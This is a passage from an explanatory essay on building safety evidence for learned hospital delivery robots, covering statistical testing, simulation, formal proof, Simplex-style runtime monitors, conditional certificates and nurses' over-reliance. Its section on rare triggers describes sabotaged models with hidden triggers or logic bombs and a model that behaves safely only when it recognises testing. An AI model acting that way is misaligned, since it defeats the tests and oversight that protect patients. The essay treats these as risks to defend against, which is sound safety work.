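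Salako and Muhammad also describe "confidence bootstrapping", in which operators start with a small deployment and expand it as safe operation builds confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) provides a useful measure for such decisions: the worst-case probability that software will run without failure for a stated future period. The hospital might start with two robots on one ward for 100 days, a total of 2,000 hours. Even if the injury rate were ten times the target, the chance of an injury in that period would be about 18%. But 2,000 hours without injury would only support a claim that the rate is below 150 per 100,000 hours, so the managers would still depend mostly on their earlier evidence.

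### Staged scenes and simulation

Another way to save time is to create dangerous situations deliberately. Suppose a patient falls into a robot's path once every 10,000 robot-hours. Waiting for 300 real falls would take three million robot-hours, so the engineers instead drop a padded dummy in front of a robot 300 times. The robot stops safely every time. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such falls. Falls would then cause fewer than one injury per million robot-hours, a tenth of the hospital's limit.

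Staging helps less with common events. If people step out in front of a robot once every ten hours, keeping the resulting injuries below one per million hours requires a failure rate under one in 100,000. The engineers would need 300,000 trials without a failure, which is impractical with people or dummies. They would also need to know how often each event happens on the wards and how closely a dummy resembles a patient.

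The larger problem is that engineers can only stage events they have thought of, and no list of events is complete in an open setting. Salako and Muhammad cite an argument that scenario testing needs a better statistical basis for deciding when to stop and estimating how much risk remains. Tests of 50 listed scenes may therefore give good evidence about those scenes but leave the overall injury rate unknown.

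Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. With 1,000 simulated robots running at normal speed, the hospital could complete 300,000 hours in under two weeks. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that sufficient testing of a complete system may be feasible where engineers have a realistic simulation they can trust. But the result applies only to the simulated hospital, so the engineers have to run some of the same scenes with real robots and compare the outcomes.

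Results in simulation can differ greatly from results on a physical robot. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) trained a robot to navigate indoors in simulation, then tested it on a physical machine. With the safety check switched off, the simulated robot broke its safety rules in 1.3% of episodes, while the physical one collided in 27.8%. The tasks weren't identical, because the physical robot had no overhead picture of the room. Even so, the simulated figure was not a safe basis for predicting the physical one.

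Agreement between simulation and real trials is harder to interpret. If the simulation predicts one collision in 100,000 encounters and the real robot has none in 300, the results agree, but the robot would probably also have none in 300 if the true rate were one in 1,000. Real trials can only check a simulation's predictions about fairly common failures. The hospital could use simulation mainly to find the scenes where the robots do worst, then run its real trials in those scenes.

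### What formal proof can cover

A proof can show that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including untested ones, without repeated trials. But large neural networks are very hard to analyse, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes neural network verification as an open problem. Tasks in such competitions include checking the pointwise robustness of image classifiers, meaning whether small changes to a given image can change its classification.

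*From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) describes small network controllers, with a few fully connected layers, as relatively straightforward to verify and puts systems that use cameras in a separate category. For camera-based systems, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a learned model to generate what the system might see from each position. The method then calculates limits on those observations, on the controller's responses and on where the system could go next. The proof depends on the generated observations covering what the real camera would see.

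Researchers at the University of York instead verify the conventional software around any learned parts. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) use RoboChart, a language for describing a robot's control software as states and the transitions between them. An engineer writes each requirement by filling in a template in restricted English. Software translates the requirement into a precise logical statement, and a verification tool checks it against the RoboChart model. The software then inserts the result into the assurance case as evidence. If the check fails, the case records that the claim is not satisfied.

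After a change to the robot's software, engineers can update the model, rerun the checks and replace the old evidence automatically. Filling in a template takes about five to ten minutes per requirement, while generating the statement and inserting the evidence took less than a second in all four case studies. The studies covered a mail robot, a painting robot's high-voltage controller, an underwater vehicle and a robot that removes screws from laptops. Yan and colleagues say the models were relatively small and don't represent industrial-scale applications.

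The mail robot most closely resembles the hospital's robots. It carries mail between eight offices, and its battery holds 20 units of charge, one of which is used in each move. One requirement was that the probability of running out of power at any given office had to be less than 0.5. The tool examined 643,972 states and confirmed this for every office, taking about 40 seconds for each.

A reviewer has to read the requirement as well as the result, because the proof shows only that the robot meets the requirement, which may be weak. A robot with a 12.5% chance of running flat at each of the eight offices would pass, even though it could be certain to run flat somewhere. A robot that nearly always got stuck could also meet another of the requirements, that there be at least one possible path on which it never gets stuck.

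The proofs also apply to a model of the control software, so someone has to show that the real software and hardware match it. They don't cover what a neural network has learned. One requirement for the laptop robot, for example, was that a component always sends its stored camera image on request. Verifying this is useful, but it provides no evidence that the robot can recognise a screw.

The hospital could use this method for its stop controller. Engineers might prove that the controller always sends a brake command after a sensor signal, that it never freezes, and that a second input can never block the command. The proof would not cover the vision-language-action model, and engineers would still need braking tests to establish the stopping distance and evidence from the wards that the sensor detects people in time.

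Corsi and colleagues extend proof a little further into the learned controller by splitting the controller into two parts. A large model interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small network. The small network also receives sensor readings, such as laser distances, and chooses the final movement. It has only two layers of 32 units, so existing tools can analyse it. The safety rule has to be proved for every list the large model could send, so it holds even if that model has completely misunderstood the scene.

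In the simulated tasks, the tools could certify 79% to 99% of the small network's possible inputs. For the rest, a run-time check called a shield replaces unsafe movements. Certification is slightly weaker than an ordinary proof because the method allows up to 0.5% of the certified region to be unsafe.

More importantly, the rules concern sensor readings, which may not capture everything in the room. In the indoor simulation, the robot had 11 laser beams spread over 180 degrees. At one metre, neighbouring beams are about 31 centimetres apart, so the pole of a drip stand could fit between them. The robot could then obey its rule and still hit the pole.

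### Why task success is not safety

Corsi and colleagues tested their physical robot in 18 episodes with the shield and also reported results with it switched off. The robot reached its goal in 61.1% of episodes either way. It had no collisions with the shield, but a collision rate of 27.8%, or five in 18, without it. The success rates alone would not have shown this difference.

Eighteen episodes leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 36% to 83%, and for the collision rate without the shield from about 10% to 53%. Zero collisions in 18 episodes rules out, with 95% confidence, only collision rates above 15%. The evidence that the shield helped is stronger. If it had made no difference and both versions had 18 independent episodes, the chance of all five collisions happening without it would have been only about 2%.

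Making a robot safer can also reduce its task success. In simulation, Corsi and colleagues tried a version based on SmolVLA, an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model. Adding the shield cut its rate of safety violations from 2.7% to zero but also lowered its success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%, so a developer who compared only success rates would have picked the less safe version.

Larger evaluations can still be too small to support safety claims. SimLingo, the simulated driving model, succeeded on about 67% of 220 routes. If each route counts as an independent trial, the margin of error is about six percentage points. That is precise enough to compare models, but estimating a rate of one injury per 100,000 hours requires far more evidence.

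Success rates also don't show how severe the failures were, so the hospital should report its safe-success rate and the severity of any violations, with the number of trials for each scene. It should also publish the intervals, because "no collisions" alone doesn't show that the collision rate could be as high as 15%.

### Faults that appear only under a rare trigger

Random trials are good at finding faults that occur at random, but much worse at finding a fault that appears only in one unusual situation. Suppose a model drives normally unless it sees a particular symbol on a wall, and the symbol appears in one encounter in a million. The chance of meeting it in 3,000 random trials is about 0.3%.

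If the symbol stays that rare, the statistics are still correct. The 3,000 passes support a failure rate below 0.1%, and the hidden fault adds only one failure in a million. The conclusion no longer holds if somebody can choose when the trigger appears. A person who knew about the symbol could print it and post it in every corridor, however rare it was during testing.

Ordinary trials would not reveal a logic bomb set for a date after they end, however many were run, and it could make all the robots fail on the same morning. If the model can recognise test conditions, even a test that recreates the trigger might not expose the harmful behaviour.

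Bayesian methods don't solve this problem. Suppose the managers think there is a 1% chance that the model contains such a fault. A sabotaged model would be about as likely to complete 300,000 clean hours as an unsabotaged one, so the probability should still be about 1% after the testing. Reducing it would take other evidence, such as an inspection of how the supplier trained the model and who could change it.

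The hospital can also limit what a hidden fault could do. A stop controller independent of the model will brake the robot whether the model is working as intended, mistaken or sabotaged, and a proof of the controller's logic covers even triggers that nobody has imagined. The controller protects patients only from dangers it can detect. If a trigger made the model deliver medicine to the wrong patient, the robot could do so at a safe speed without touching anyone, and the controller would not stop it.

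## Checking the claim while the robot works

A monitor that compared the robot's route with the order ward staff had entered could catch the delivery to the wrong patient that the stop controller would miss. The invented hospital also needs monitors because it can't wait four years for test results. Its managers will have to accept the robots on weaker evidence and then keep checking whether the claims still hold.

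### From a prediction to a log entry

Suppose robot 12 is taking antibiotics to bed 14. Once a second, the monitor makes two predictions. It uses the order and the map to work out what the robot should do to deliver correctly, which is to turn left at the nurses' station. It also works out where the robot will be over the next two seconds, based on the learned model's current command.

The monitor then compares these predictions with what the robot does and with fixed limits. A right turn at the nurses' station doesn't match the order, and a path that passes within 40 centimetres of a person breaks a limit. As in the 2022 architecture, a decision module leaves the learned model in control or switches to a fallback. After a wrong turn, the fallback might park the robot against the wall and call a nurse. If the path is too close to someone, the fallback brakes the robot. The robot logs the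 time, the ward, the software version, the prediction, the measured movement and which controller was active.

The monitor looks two seconds ahead because of the time the robot needs to stop. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, calculate the shortest useful warning as:

*required time = reaction time + braking time + safety margin*

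Braking time is speed divided by deceleration, so a hospital robot moving at 1 metre per second that slows at 1.25 metres per second squared stops in 0.8 seconds, after 40 centimetres. If the monitor checks once a second, it may take up to a second to detect a problem. With a margin of 0.2 seconds, the monitor therefore needs to predict two seconds ahead. A monitor that predicted only one second ahead could correctly predict a collision too late to prevent it.

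### The Simplex architecture

Since the 1990s, engineers have combined a complex controller with a simple fallback in a design called Simplex. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi wrote *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995) to help factories and armed forces that were afraid to upgrade working software. In one anecdote, a plant never adopted a better production process because the last change to its control code had halted everything.

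The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. Sha and colleagues pointed out that this doesn't help against design errors, because every copy contains the same errors. They wanted a backup that works differently but meets the same requirements, as an oxygen mask does when an aircraft's pressurised air fails. In their demonstration, a computer balanced an upside-down pendulum while audience members put bugs into the control program. The bugs could not make the computer balance it any worse than the backup would have. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

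The difficult part is deciding when to switch. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the machine within its safety limits from then on. The decision module has to switch to the fallback before the machine leaves this set.

The hospital robot's braking distance in metres is about 0.4 times the square of its speed in metres per second. At 1 metre per second it needs about 40 centimetres to stop, so it is in a recoverable state if a patient is standing 80 centimetres ahead. If she is 30 centimetres ahead, the state is no longer recoverable, even though the robot hasn't touched her yet. The decision module also has to allow for the distance the robot covers before the next check. If the stop controller checks 20 times a second, this adds 5 centimetres, so the controller has to brake while the patient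 is at least 45 centimetres away. The monitor checks only once a second, so it has to react when she is still 1.4 metres away.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, tried this on a simulated delivery robot. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path, because the pavement was 2 metres wide. The fallback steered towards a point on the path 1 metre ahead, at no more than 0.5 metres per second. To find the states from which the fallback could recover, they ran about 1.19 million simulations, from 11,907 starting positions and angles on 100 random paths. Within the region where the fallback always recovered, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. The slowest recovery took 12.45 seconds, so the decision module waited that long before handing control back.

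They then compared eight controllers on two tracks, with 30 runs of each. They got a bad learned controller by stopping its training early. These are the results on a square track with sharp corners.

| Controller | Largest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Undertrained model alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained model with fallback | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fully trained model alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
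| Fully trained model with fallback | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

The fallback kept even the undertrained model within the limit, but with only 6 centimetres to spare. The robot also strayed about 25 centimetres further than the analysis had predicted. Jäger and colleagues blame the sharp corners, which produced situations their analysis hadn't covered. A list of recoverable states therefore has the same problem as a list of hazards in an open context, because it covers only the situations somebody simulated.

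On this track, the fallback alone was about as fast as either combination and stayed closer to the path, so the learned models improved neither speed nor path-following. On a gently curved track, the fully trained model with the fallback was slightly faster than the fallback alone, at 0.543 metres per second against 0.498. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the success of Simplex depends on switching rules that are safe without sacrificing performance. The hospital should compare the fallback alone with the combined system in its own corridors. If the fallback is in control most of the time, a simpler robot might work just as well.

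### Missed dangers and shared faults

For a rough estimate of the injury rate, the managers can treat the monitor and the stop controller as a single check. Suppose the learned model issues one command per 100 robot-hours that would injure someone, and the check misses one such command in 1,000. The injury rate is then:

*1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000 per robot-hour*

This just reaches the hospital's limit. But multiplying the two numbers assumes that the check works as well when the model goes wrong as it does at other times. Suppose the cleaners switch to a disinfectant that leaves a film on both the camera and the range sensor. The model fails to detect a patient and the check fails to detect her too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If 1% of the dangerous commands come from a fault that also blinds the check, the rate becomes:

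*1/100 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1/9,100 per robot-hour*

That is 11 times the limit. The fleet would injure someone about every 45 days, and the managers would probably learn about the fault from the injuries, since the log wouldn't flag commands that the check had missed.

A second monitor of the same kind would hardly help. Even if it caught 99.9% of the dangers the first one missed in normal conditions, the film would blind both, and the rate would still be about one injury in 10,000 hours. Reducing the share of common-cause faults from 1% to 0.1% would lower the rate to about one in 50,000 hours, which is still twice the limit. The hospital would do better to give the check its own type of sensor, power supply and map.

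*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The safety guarantee depends on the fallback and the decision module working correctly, so a fault in the battery that powers all three could break that guarantee. A learned monitor, such as a vision-language model, may also misread the same scenes as the vision-language-action model it checks, because developers usually build vision-language-action models on top of vision-language models.

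Ordinary tests can easily miss faults that the model and the check share. Suppose the engineers inject 2,995 dangerous commands and the check catches them all, which would support a miss rate below one in 1,000. If they used clean sensors every time, the result would not apply to robots with a film on their sensors. The engineers should list everything that the model and the check have in common, then repeat the test with each item at fault, for example with dirty sensors, a weak battery or an outdated map.

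### When stopping does harm

A monitor that checks once a second makes 3,600 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, a robot makes 36 needless stops in 100 hours, along with about one necessary stop. Across the fleet, that is 72 needless stops and two necessary ones a day.

Even if every needless stop lasted 12.45 seconds, the fleet would lose only about 15 minutes a day. The stops affect privacy more, because the hospital agreed to save 30 seconds of video each time a robot brakes hard. With 74 stops a day, it would keep 37 minutes of video instead of the five minutes it had planned for. Staff may also stop taking the robots' alarms seriously.

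The most serious problem is that a stop can hurt someone. A patient walking close behind a robot may bump into it and fall. A robot that stops in a fire door holds it open, and one that stops in a lift doorway may delay a patient on the way to surgery. At this false alarm rate, the robots make 36,000 needless stops in 100,000 hours. If one of those stops injured someone, that injury alone would use up the hospital's limit.

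The engineers could make the robots wait for two alarms in a row before braking. This would remove nearly all the false alarms if they were independent, but low sun on a polished floor could easily cause several in a row. Waiting would also add a second to the reaction time, and a robot at full speed travels a metre in that second. A better compromise is to slow to 0.5 metres per second at the first alarm and stop at the second. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, about 10 centimetres.

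Some machines can't safely stop. Sha and colleagues provide for a dedicated safety controller in systems that aren't fail-safe, meaning those that could cause damage when something goes wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is to roll the aircraft and pull up.

A hospital robot could similarly clear a doorway before stopping. But a fallback that steers must find free space, so it is more complicated than a brake and harder to verify. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, some engineers require thorough verification of the fallback, while others assume nothing about its safety, and either approach can provide formal guarantees. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed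 that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the fallback is safe. In one of its case studies, neural networks prevented collisions between F-16 aircraft even though they occasionally produced unsafe commands. The checks then have to be correct, so the hospital would verify them instead of the fallback.

### Comparing a machine with its declared behaviour

The monitor also needs a standard to compare the robot with. Each machine could supply a description of its own intended behaviour. In the 2023 drone study, Iqbal and colleagues proposed that two drones working together exchange digital twins, which they define as abstract models fed with real-time data. Each drone could then compare its partner's actual behaviour with the twin it received.

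Their example twin has 23 states, including detecting an object, keeping a distance and three strengths of braking. The researchers chose its safety rules using a hazard analysis that looks for missing, unwanted or badly timed control actions. One rule is to stay at least 40 metres from other drones. The twin broadcasts the drone's expected positions, and the partner compares these with its own estimate, based on the drone's location, speed, acceleration and remaining route. If the drone's behaviour deviates from the twin, possible responses include avoiding it, slowing down and stopping.

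Iqbal and colleagues illustrate the method with a delivery scenario but report no detection rates or false alarm rates. Speed would matter in practice, because two drones approaching each other at 10 metres per second each would cover the 40 metres in two seconds.

A match between the twin and the drone is evidence of what the researchers call honesty, but a drone could declare a dangerous manoeuvre and then carry it out as declared. In Buhnova's account of the method, the partner therefore checks the twin for malicious actions first. The method also has limited use in a hospital, because two robots meeting in a corridor could check each other but not the patients, who don't broadcast their movements in advance.

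A twin's forecasts can be wrong as well. *Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems* (Le and Nguyen, 2026) describes a monitor that flags unreliable forecasts by estimating how errors spread from one agent to the next. In simulated networks of 8 to 64 agents, it beat a comparison monitor where errors persisted or grew, but not where they died out. When the comparison monitor received the same information about how errors spread, the first monitor's remaining advantage was too small to be conclusive.

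Le and Nguyen also used a twin to choose between possible changes to a network. In one experiment with a simplified twin, picking the change whose effects the twin could track most accurately gave worse results than picking at random. Picking the change with the best predicted outcome worked much better. These networks are very different from a hospital ward, but a robot's designers could make the same mistake. For example, stopping completely is probably the easiest action to predict, but it may be the wrong choice for a robot in a fire door.

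### Vision-language models as early warners

A general-purpose vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, might recognise dangers that nobody had written a rule for. Farooq and colleagues tested three such models (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision) on 34,912 frames from 25 recorded robot runs, some indoors and some in outdoor crowds. For each frame, a model received between 2 and 32 recent images, with or without data on speed and nearby obstacles, and had to classify the situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe.

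The labels depended mainly on distance. In one of the indoor datasets, a frame counted as unsafe if the robot touched something or came within 60 centimetres of a pedestrian, a stricter limit than the hospital's 40 centimetres.

The best of the 96 configurations classified 73.4% of the frames correctly. This is barely better than no monitor, because 71.6% of the frames were safe and a program that always answered "safe" would have got those right. No configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 out of 1,419.

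Warning of a collision beforehand is more useful than recognising it as it happens. The researchers therefore treated an answer of "potentially unsafe" as a warning and looked at when warnings came before 86 unsafe events. In their most generous test, a warning counted as useful if it left the robot enough time to stop and came no more than five seconds earlier than necessary. They tested 24 configurations this way, including these three.

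| Configuration | Useful | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL with 2 images | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL with 6 images | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen with 6 images and sensor data | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |

InternVL with six images gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events, but a program that warned all the time would have done so before all 86. This configuration classified only 54% of the frames correctly. Even if it misclassified every unsafe and potentially unsafe frame, it must also have misclassified about 6,000 of the 25,000 safe frames, or 24%. At one check a second, a hospital robot with that error rate would get more than 800 false alarms an hour.

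Using the model's confidence to filter its warnings might make things worse. When InternVL had only camera images, its reported confidence tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Qwen's confidence was more informative, but Qwen gave fewer useful warnings.

The three models are fairly small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and had no special training for the task, so larger or specially trained models may do better. The researchers also tested them only on recordings, where a warning could not change what the robot did next. On this evidence, the hospital might use such a model to pick out log entries for people to review, but could not rely on it to miss at most one danger in 1,000.

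### Narrowing or withdrawing the claim

When the checks show that something has changed, the claim may have to change too. Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, allow for some of these changes in advance. Fraunhofer IESE's *ConSerts* explains that a final safety case is virtually impossible to complete during development if systems connect to each other only during operation. Schneider and Trapp (2013) describe how to specify these certificates and convert them into models that a system can evaluate while it runs.

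During development, engineers write down several possible guarantees, with the conditions for each, and assessors review them all. During operation, the system only has to check which conditions hold. It doesn't write its own safety argument. The invented hospital's robots might have this certificate:

| Conditions the robot confirms | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| The range sensor passes its self-test, the monitor is running and the hospital's alarm system is connected. | Safe deliveries at up to 1 metre per second on all four wards |
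| The range sensor passes and the monitor is running, but the alarm system is disconnected. | Safe deliveries at up to 0.5 metres per second, outside narrow corridors |
| The range sensor fails its self-test or the monitor isn't running. | None, so the robot stays where it is until staff move it |

In the second row, the narrow corridors are off limits because the robot would no longer receive resuscitation calls and might block the team. A certificate like this can react within a second, but only to conditions that the robot can test for. For example, a sensor can pass its self-test and still fail to detect people stepping through a new plastic curtain.

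A dynamic safety case can deal with slower and less obvious changes. In the approach Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) describe in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, engineers collect safety performance indicators during operation and update the case. They contrast this with the traditional view that arguments should not need frequent updates, and that an argument was invalid from the start if operation forces a change to it. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, which uses an aviation example, gives the goal as proactive safety management. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* combines dynamic cases with modular ones, which split the argument into connected parts.

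To use this approach, the hospital would attach a measurement to each important assumption. Assumption A1 was that the range sensor registers anyone in the robot's path from at least 50 centimetres away. Suppose the managers accepted the case expecting one late detection per 1,000 encounters, but after a ward hangs plastic curtains, it logs six in 1,000. If the true rate hadn't changed, the chance of six or more would be less than one in 1,000, so something has probably changed. Two late detections would have been weak evidence of a change, because two or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

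The managers should set the threshold before they see the data. They might decide that four late detections in 1,000 encounters will automatically limit the robots on that ward to 0.5 metres per second. Chance alone would trigger this limit about 2% of the time, which is tolerable. At the lower speed a robot can stop in about 10 centimetres, so it can stop in time if someone appears 20 centimetres ahead. If late detections at even shorter distances continued, the managers would withdraw the claim for that ward and keep it for the other three. Software should be allowed to narrow a claim immediately, but a person should have to approve widening it again.

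Measurements like this can reveal a problem much sooner than injuries can. At the hospital's limit, the fleet would injure someone once every 500 days. But the model issues about two dangerous commands a day, and the check catches nearly all of them. If the model issued twice as many, the number caught in a month would rise from about 60 to about 120, which would be hard to miss.

However, the log records when the sensor first registered a person, so it omits anyone the sensor missed. If a film gradually built up on the sensors, the robots would log fewer dangerous commands and the figures would seem to improve. The managers should therefore investigate an unexplained fall in alarms as seriously as a rise. They could also have engineers put a padded dummy in front of a few robots every week to confirm that the check still works.

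### What a reputation score leaves out

Another way to use the log is to turn it into a reputation score. Buhnova includes Bayesian methods among the ways of calculating trust scores, and a common one is the beta reputation score. For *g* good runs and *b* bad ones, the score is:

*(g + 1) / (g + b + 2)*

The added numbers give a robot with no runs yet a score of 0.5. A robot with 98 good runs out of 100 scores 99/102, or 0.97. The hospital could use such scores to decide which robots to inspect first. Buhnova also discusses restricting a machine's functions when its reputation falls below a threshold, and recommends adapting the restriction to reduce the harm from misjudging it.

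The score can't represent rare, severe harm. Suppose the two bad runs were late deliveries. Another robot has completed 9,999 good runs out of 10,000, but in the other run it knocked over a patient and broke her hip. The second robot scores 0.9998, much better than the robot that was late twice. If each run takes six minutes, its injury rate is one per 1,000 robot-hours, or 100 times the hospital's limit.

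It is better to leave injuries out of the score and have each one trigger an investigation, whatever the robot's reputation. The hospital could instead count an injury as 1,000 bad runs, which would lower the second robot's score to 0.91, but the score would then depend mostly on that arbitrary number.

Someone could also manipulate the scores. Buhnova describes machines that alternate between good and bad service to avoid a low score, and others that leave and rejoin with a clean record. A faulty hospital robot might get a clean record by accident if the supplier repaired it and returned it with a new serial number. Machines that rate one another can also inflate the scores of bad machines.

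The score also does not measure how much people trust the robot. In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 studies of models that robots can use to assess trust. They emphasise that human trust depends on relationships and context as well as performance.

Context also complicates the score itself. The 2022 proposal would adjust a robot's reputation when it moves to a new setting but doesn't specify by how much. Suppose the robot with 98 good runs moves from the orthopaedic ward to the children's ward, where four of its first ten runs go badly. If it keeps its old record, its score falls only from 0.97 to 0.94. If it starts a new record, the same ten runs give it 0.58, which is a much clearer warning.

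Starting over discards evidence that may still be relevant, such as evidence about the brakes. As a compromise, the hospital could count each old run as a tenth of a run, which would give a score of 0.76 after the same ten runs. The managers would have to justify the fraction by comparing the two wards. Even a tenth might be too generous, because children run and some are too short to be detected by a range sensor mounted at adult waist height.

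## Showing that people rely on the robot to the right degree

Even if a robot's light turns amber in time, a patient can still get hurt if nobody notices it and moves her. The invented hospital's claim about its nurses therefore needs evidence of how they respond to the light. Managers can use logs and tests to measure how often the light is right, but they also need to know what nurses do when it is right and, more importantly, when it is wrong.

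### Why questionnaires aren't enough

The easiest way to find out whether people trust a robot is to ask them. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) lists nine trust questionnaires with 6 to 40 items each, and notes that self-reports are the most common measure. According to *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025), computational models of trust in robots also learn mostly from questionnaires and rarely use reaction times or physical behaviour.

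But people don't always act on the trust they report. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot behaved erratically and made odd requests. Participants rated the robot as less reliable and trustworthy, yet were just as willing to obey it, even when this damaged property or leaked information. Judged by a questionnaire alone, they would have seemed suitably wary. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that people working with AI systems can likewise report changed beliefs without changing how much they rely on the system. One reason is that people also rely on machines to save time or effort, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. A nurse with two other patients calling might leave a robot unattended even though she distrusts it.

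A trust score is also hard to interpret on its own. If the hospital's nurses rate their trust at 5.8 out of 7, that could be too high or too low, depending on how good the robot is. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes this point about research on explainable AI, where many studies still measure trust with a single overall rating.

Liebherr and colleagues describe three ways to assess calibration. Researchers can compare people's trust in better and worse systems, track whether trust changes as a system's trustworthiness changes, or measure how far people's behaviour departs from the ideal. The first is the most common because it is easy to do, but it can miss over-trust. Nurses might rate their trust in a good robot at 6 and in a bad one at 5, ranking them correctly but still trusting both too much. The hospital should therefore mainly measure behaviour.

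Questionnaires can still help explain that behaviour. If a nurse answers that she leaves robots alone because she thinks they can see through curtains, the hospital can correct her. Eye tracking could show whether she looks at the light at all.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

The managers need two rates:

*over-reliance = wrong signals that people follow / all wrong signals*

*under-reliance = right signals that people don't follow / all right signals*

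Suppose the hospital runs a trial on a training ward, with actors as patients. A green light on the robot means that a nurse may leave it unattended. The light comes on 200 times and is right 180 times. The other 20 times, engineers have made it wrong, for example by wetting the floor. A nurse follows the light if she leaves the robot unattended.

| Green light | Nurse leaves the robot alone | Nurse steps in | Total |
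|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |

The nurses fail to follow 5% of the light's right signals (under-reliance) and follow 80% of its wrong ones (over-reliance). With only 20 wrong signals, the 95% interval for over-reliance runs from about 58% to 92%. A manager might miss this problem if they saw only that nurses follow the light 93.5% of the time and that it is right 90% of the time, because those figures are close. Overall reliance would also have been 93.5% if the nurses had followed all 180 right signals and only seven wrong ones, but over-reliance would then have been 35%.

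The nurses respond correctly 175 times, but would be correct 180 times if they always left the robot alone. Their judgement can still be useful, because the nine needless interventions might take only a few minutes each, while one of the four useful ones might prevent a broken hip.

This trial also shows a gap in the nurses' claim, which limits how often the light may be wrongly green but not how often nurses may follow it when it is wrong. These nurses easily meet the managers' requirement to leave a green robot alone at least 90% of the time. Suppose the robots leave their operating domain 100 times a day and the light is wrongly green once in every 1,000 exits. The light would be wrong every ten days, and with 80% over-reliance a nurse would follow it about every 12 or 13 days. Nurses could follow a wrong light more often than this, because a dark corridor might both confuse the robot's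 sensors and stop the nurse from seeing the water.

Some errors are impossible for a nurse to spot. If the water was visible in only 12 of the 20 cases, and the nurses intervened in four of those, they over-relied on the robot in 67% of the cases where they could have spotted its error. Training might reduce that figure. Improving the light is the only way the hospital can deal with the eight errors that nurses couldn't see.

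Observing additional ordinary encounters would hardly narrow the interval. If the light were wrong once in 1,000 encounters, 2,000 encounters would produce about two errors. The managers need about 60 errors to measure over-reliance of around 80% to within ten percentage points, so they have to stage them. If the light is wrong in every tenth encounter, nurses will probably become more careful than they would be on a real ward, so the trial may underestimate over-reliance.

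Nurses can also behave correctly for the wrong reason. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and researchers typically test this by changing that trustworthiness and measuring reliance. The hospital could give one group of nurses a light that is right 99% of the time and another group a light that is right 80% of the time. If both groups stepped in equally often after a week, their reliance would probably come from habit.

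### Following a robot after seeing it fail

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the best-known experiment on over-reliance on robots. In it, 42 volunteers, mostly students, followed an "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, to a conference room. Some volunteers saw it enter the wrong room and circle twice. Others saw it stop, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had come in by.

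All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it perform badly. Thirteen is a small sample, but the result supports, with 95% confidence, a true rate of at least 79% for following the robot after seeing it perform badly. In further tests the robot made obvious errors during the emergency itself. People then questioned its directions, but some still followed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

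The main experiment measured whether a bad record put people off following the robot. It doesn't provide an over-reliance rate, because the back exit was a real exit. There is also some doubt about whether the volunteers trusted the robot. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) point out that the experimenters asked participants whether using the robot meant they trusted it, which may have suggested the answer. In one of Weerawardhana and colleagues' own studies, 50 people imagined meeting an unfamiliar robot and explained what they would do. In a fire, 94% said they would follow it, but only 26% would hand over identification and 32% would unplug another robot's cable. A typical explanation for following it was "my only option is to follow". Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that trust requires a choice, and that people in a burning building may not feel they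 have one.

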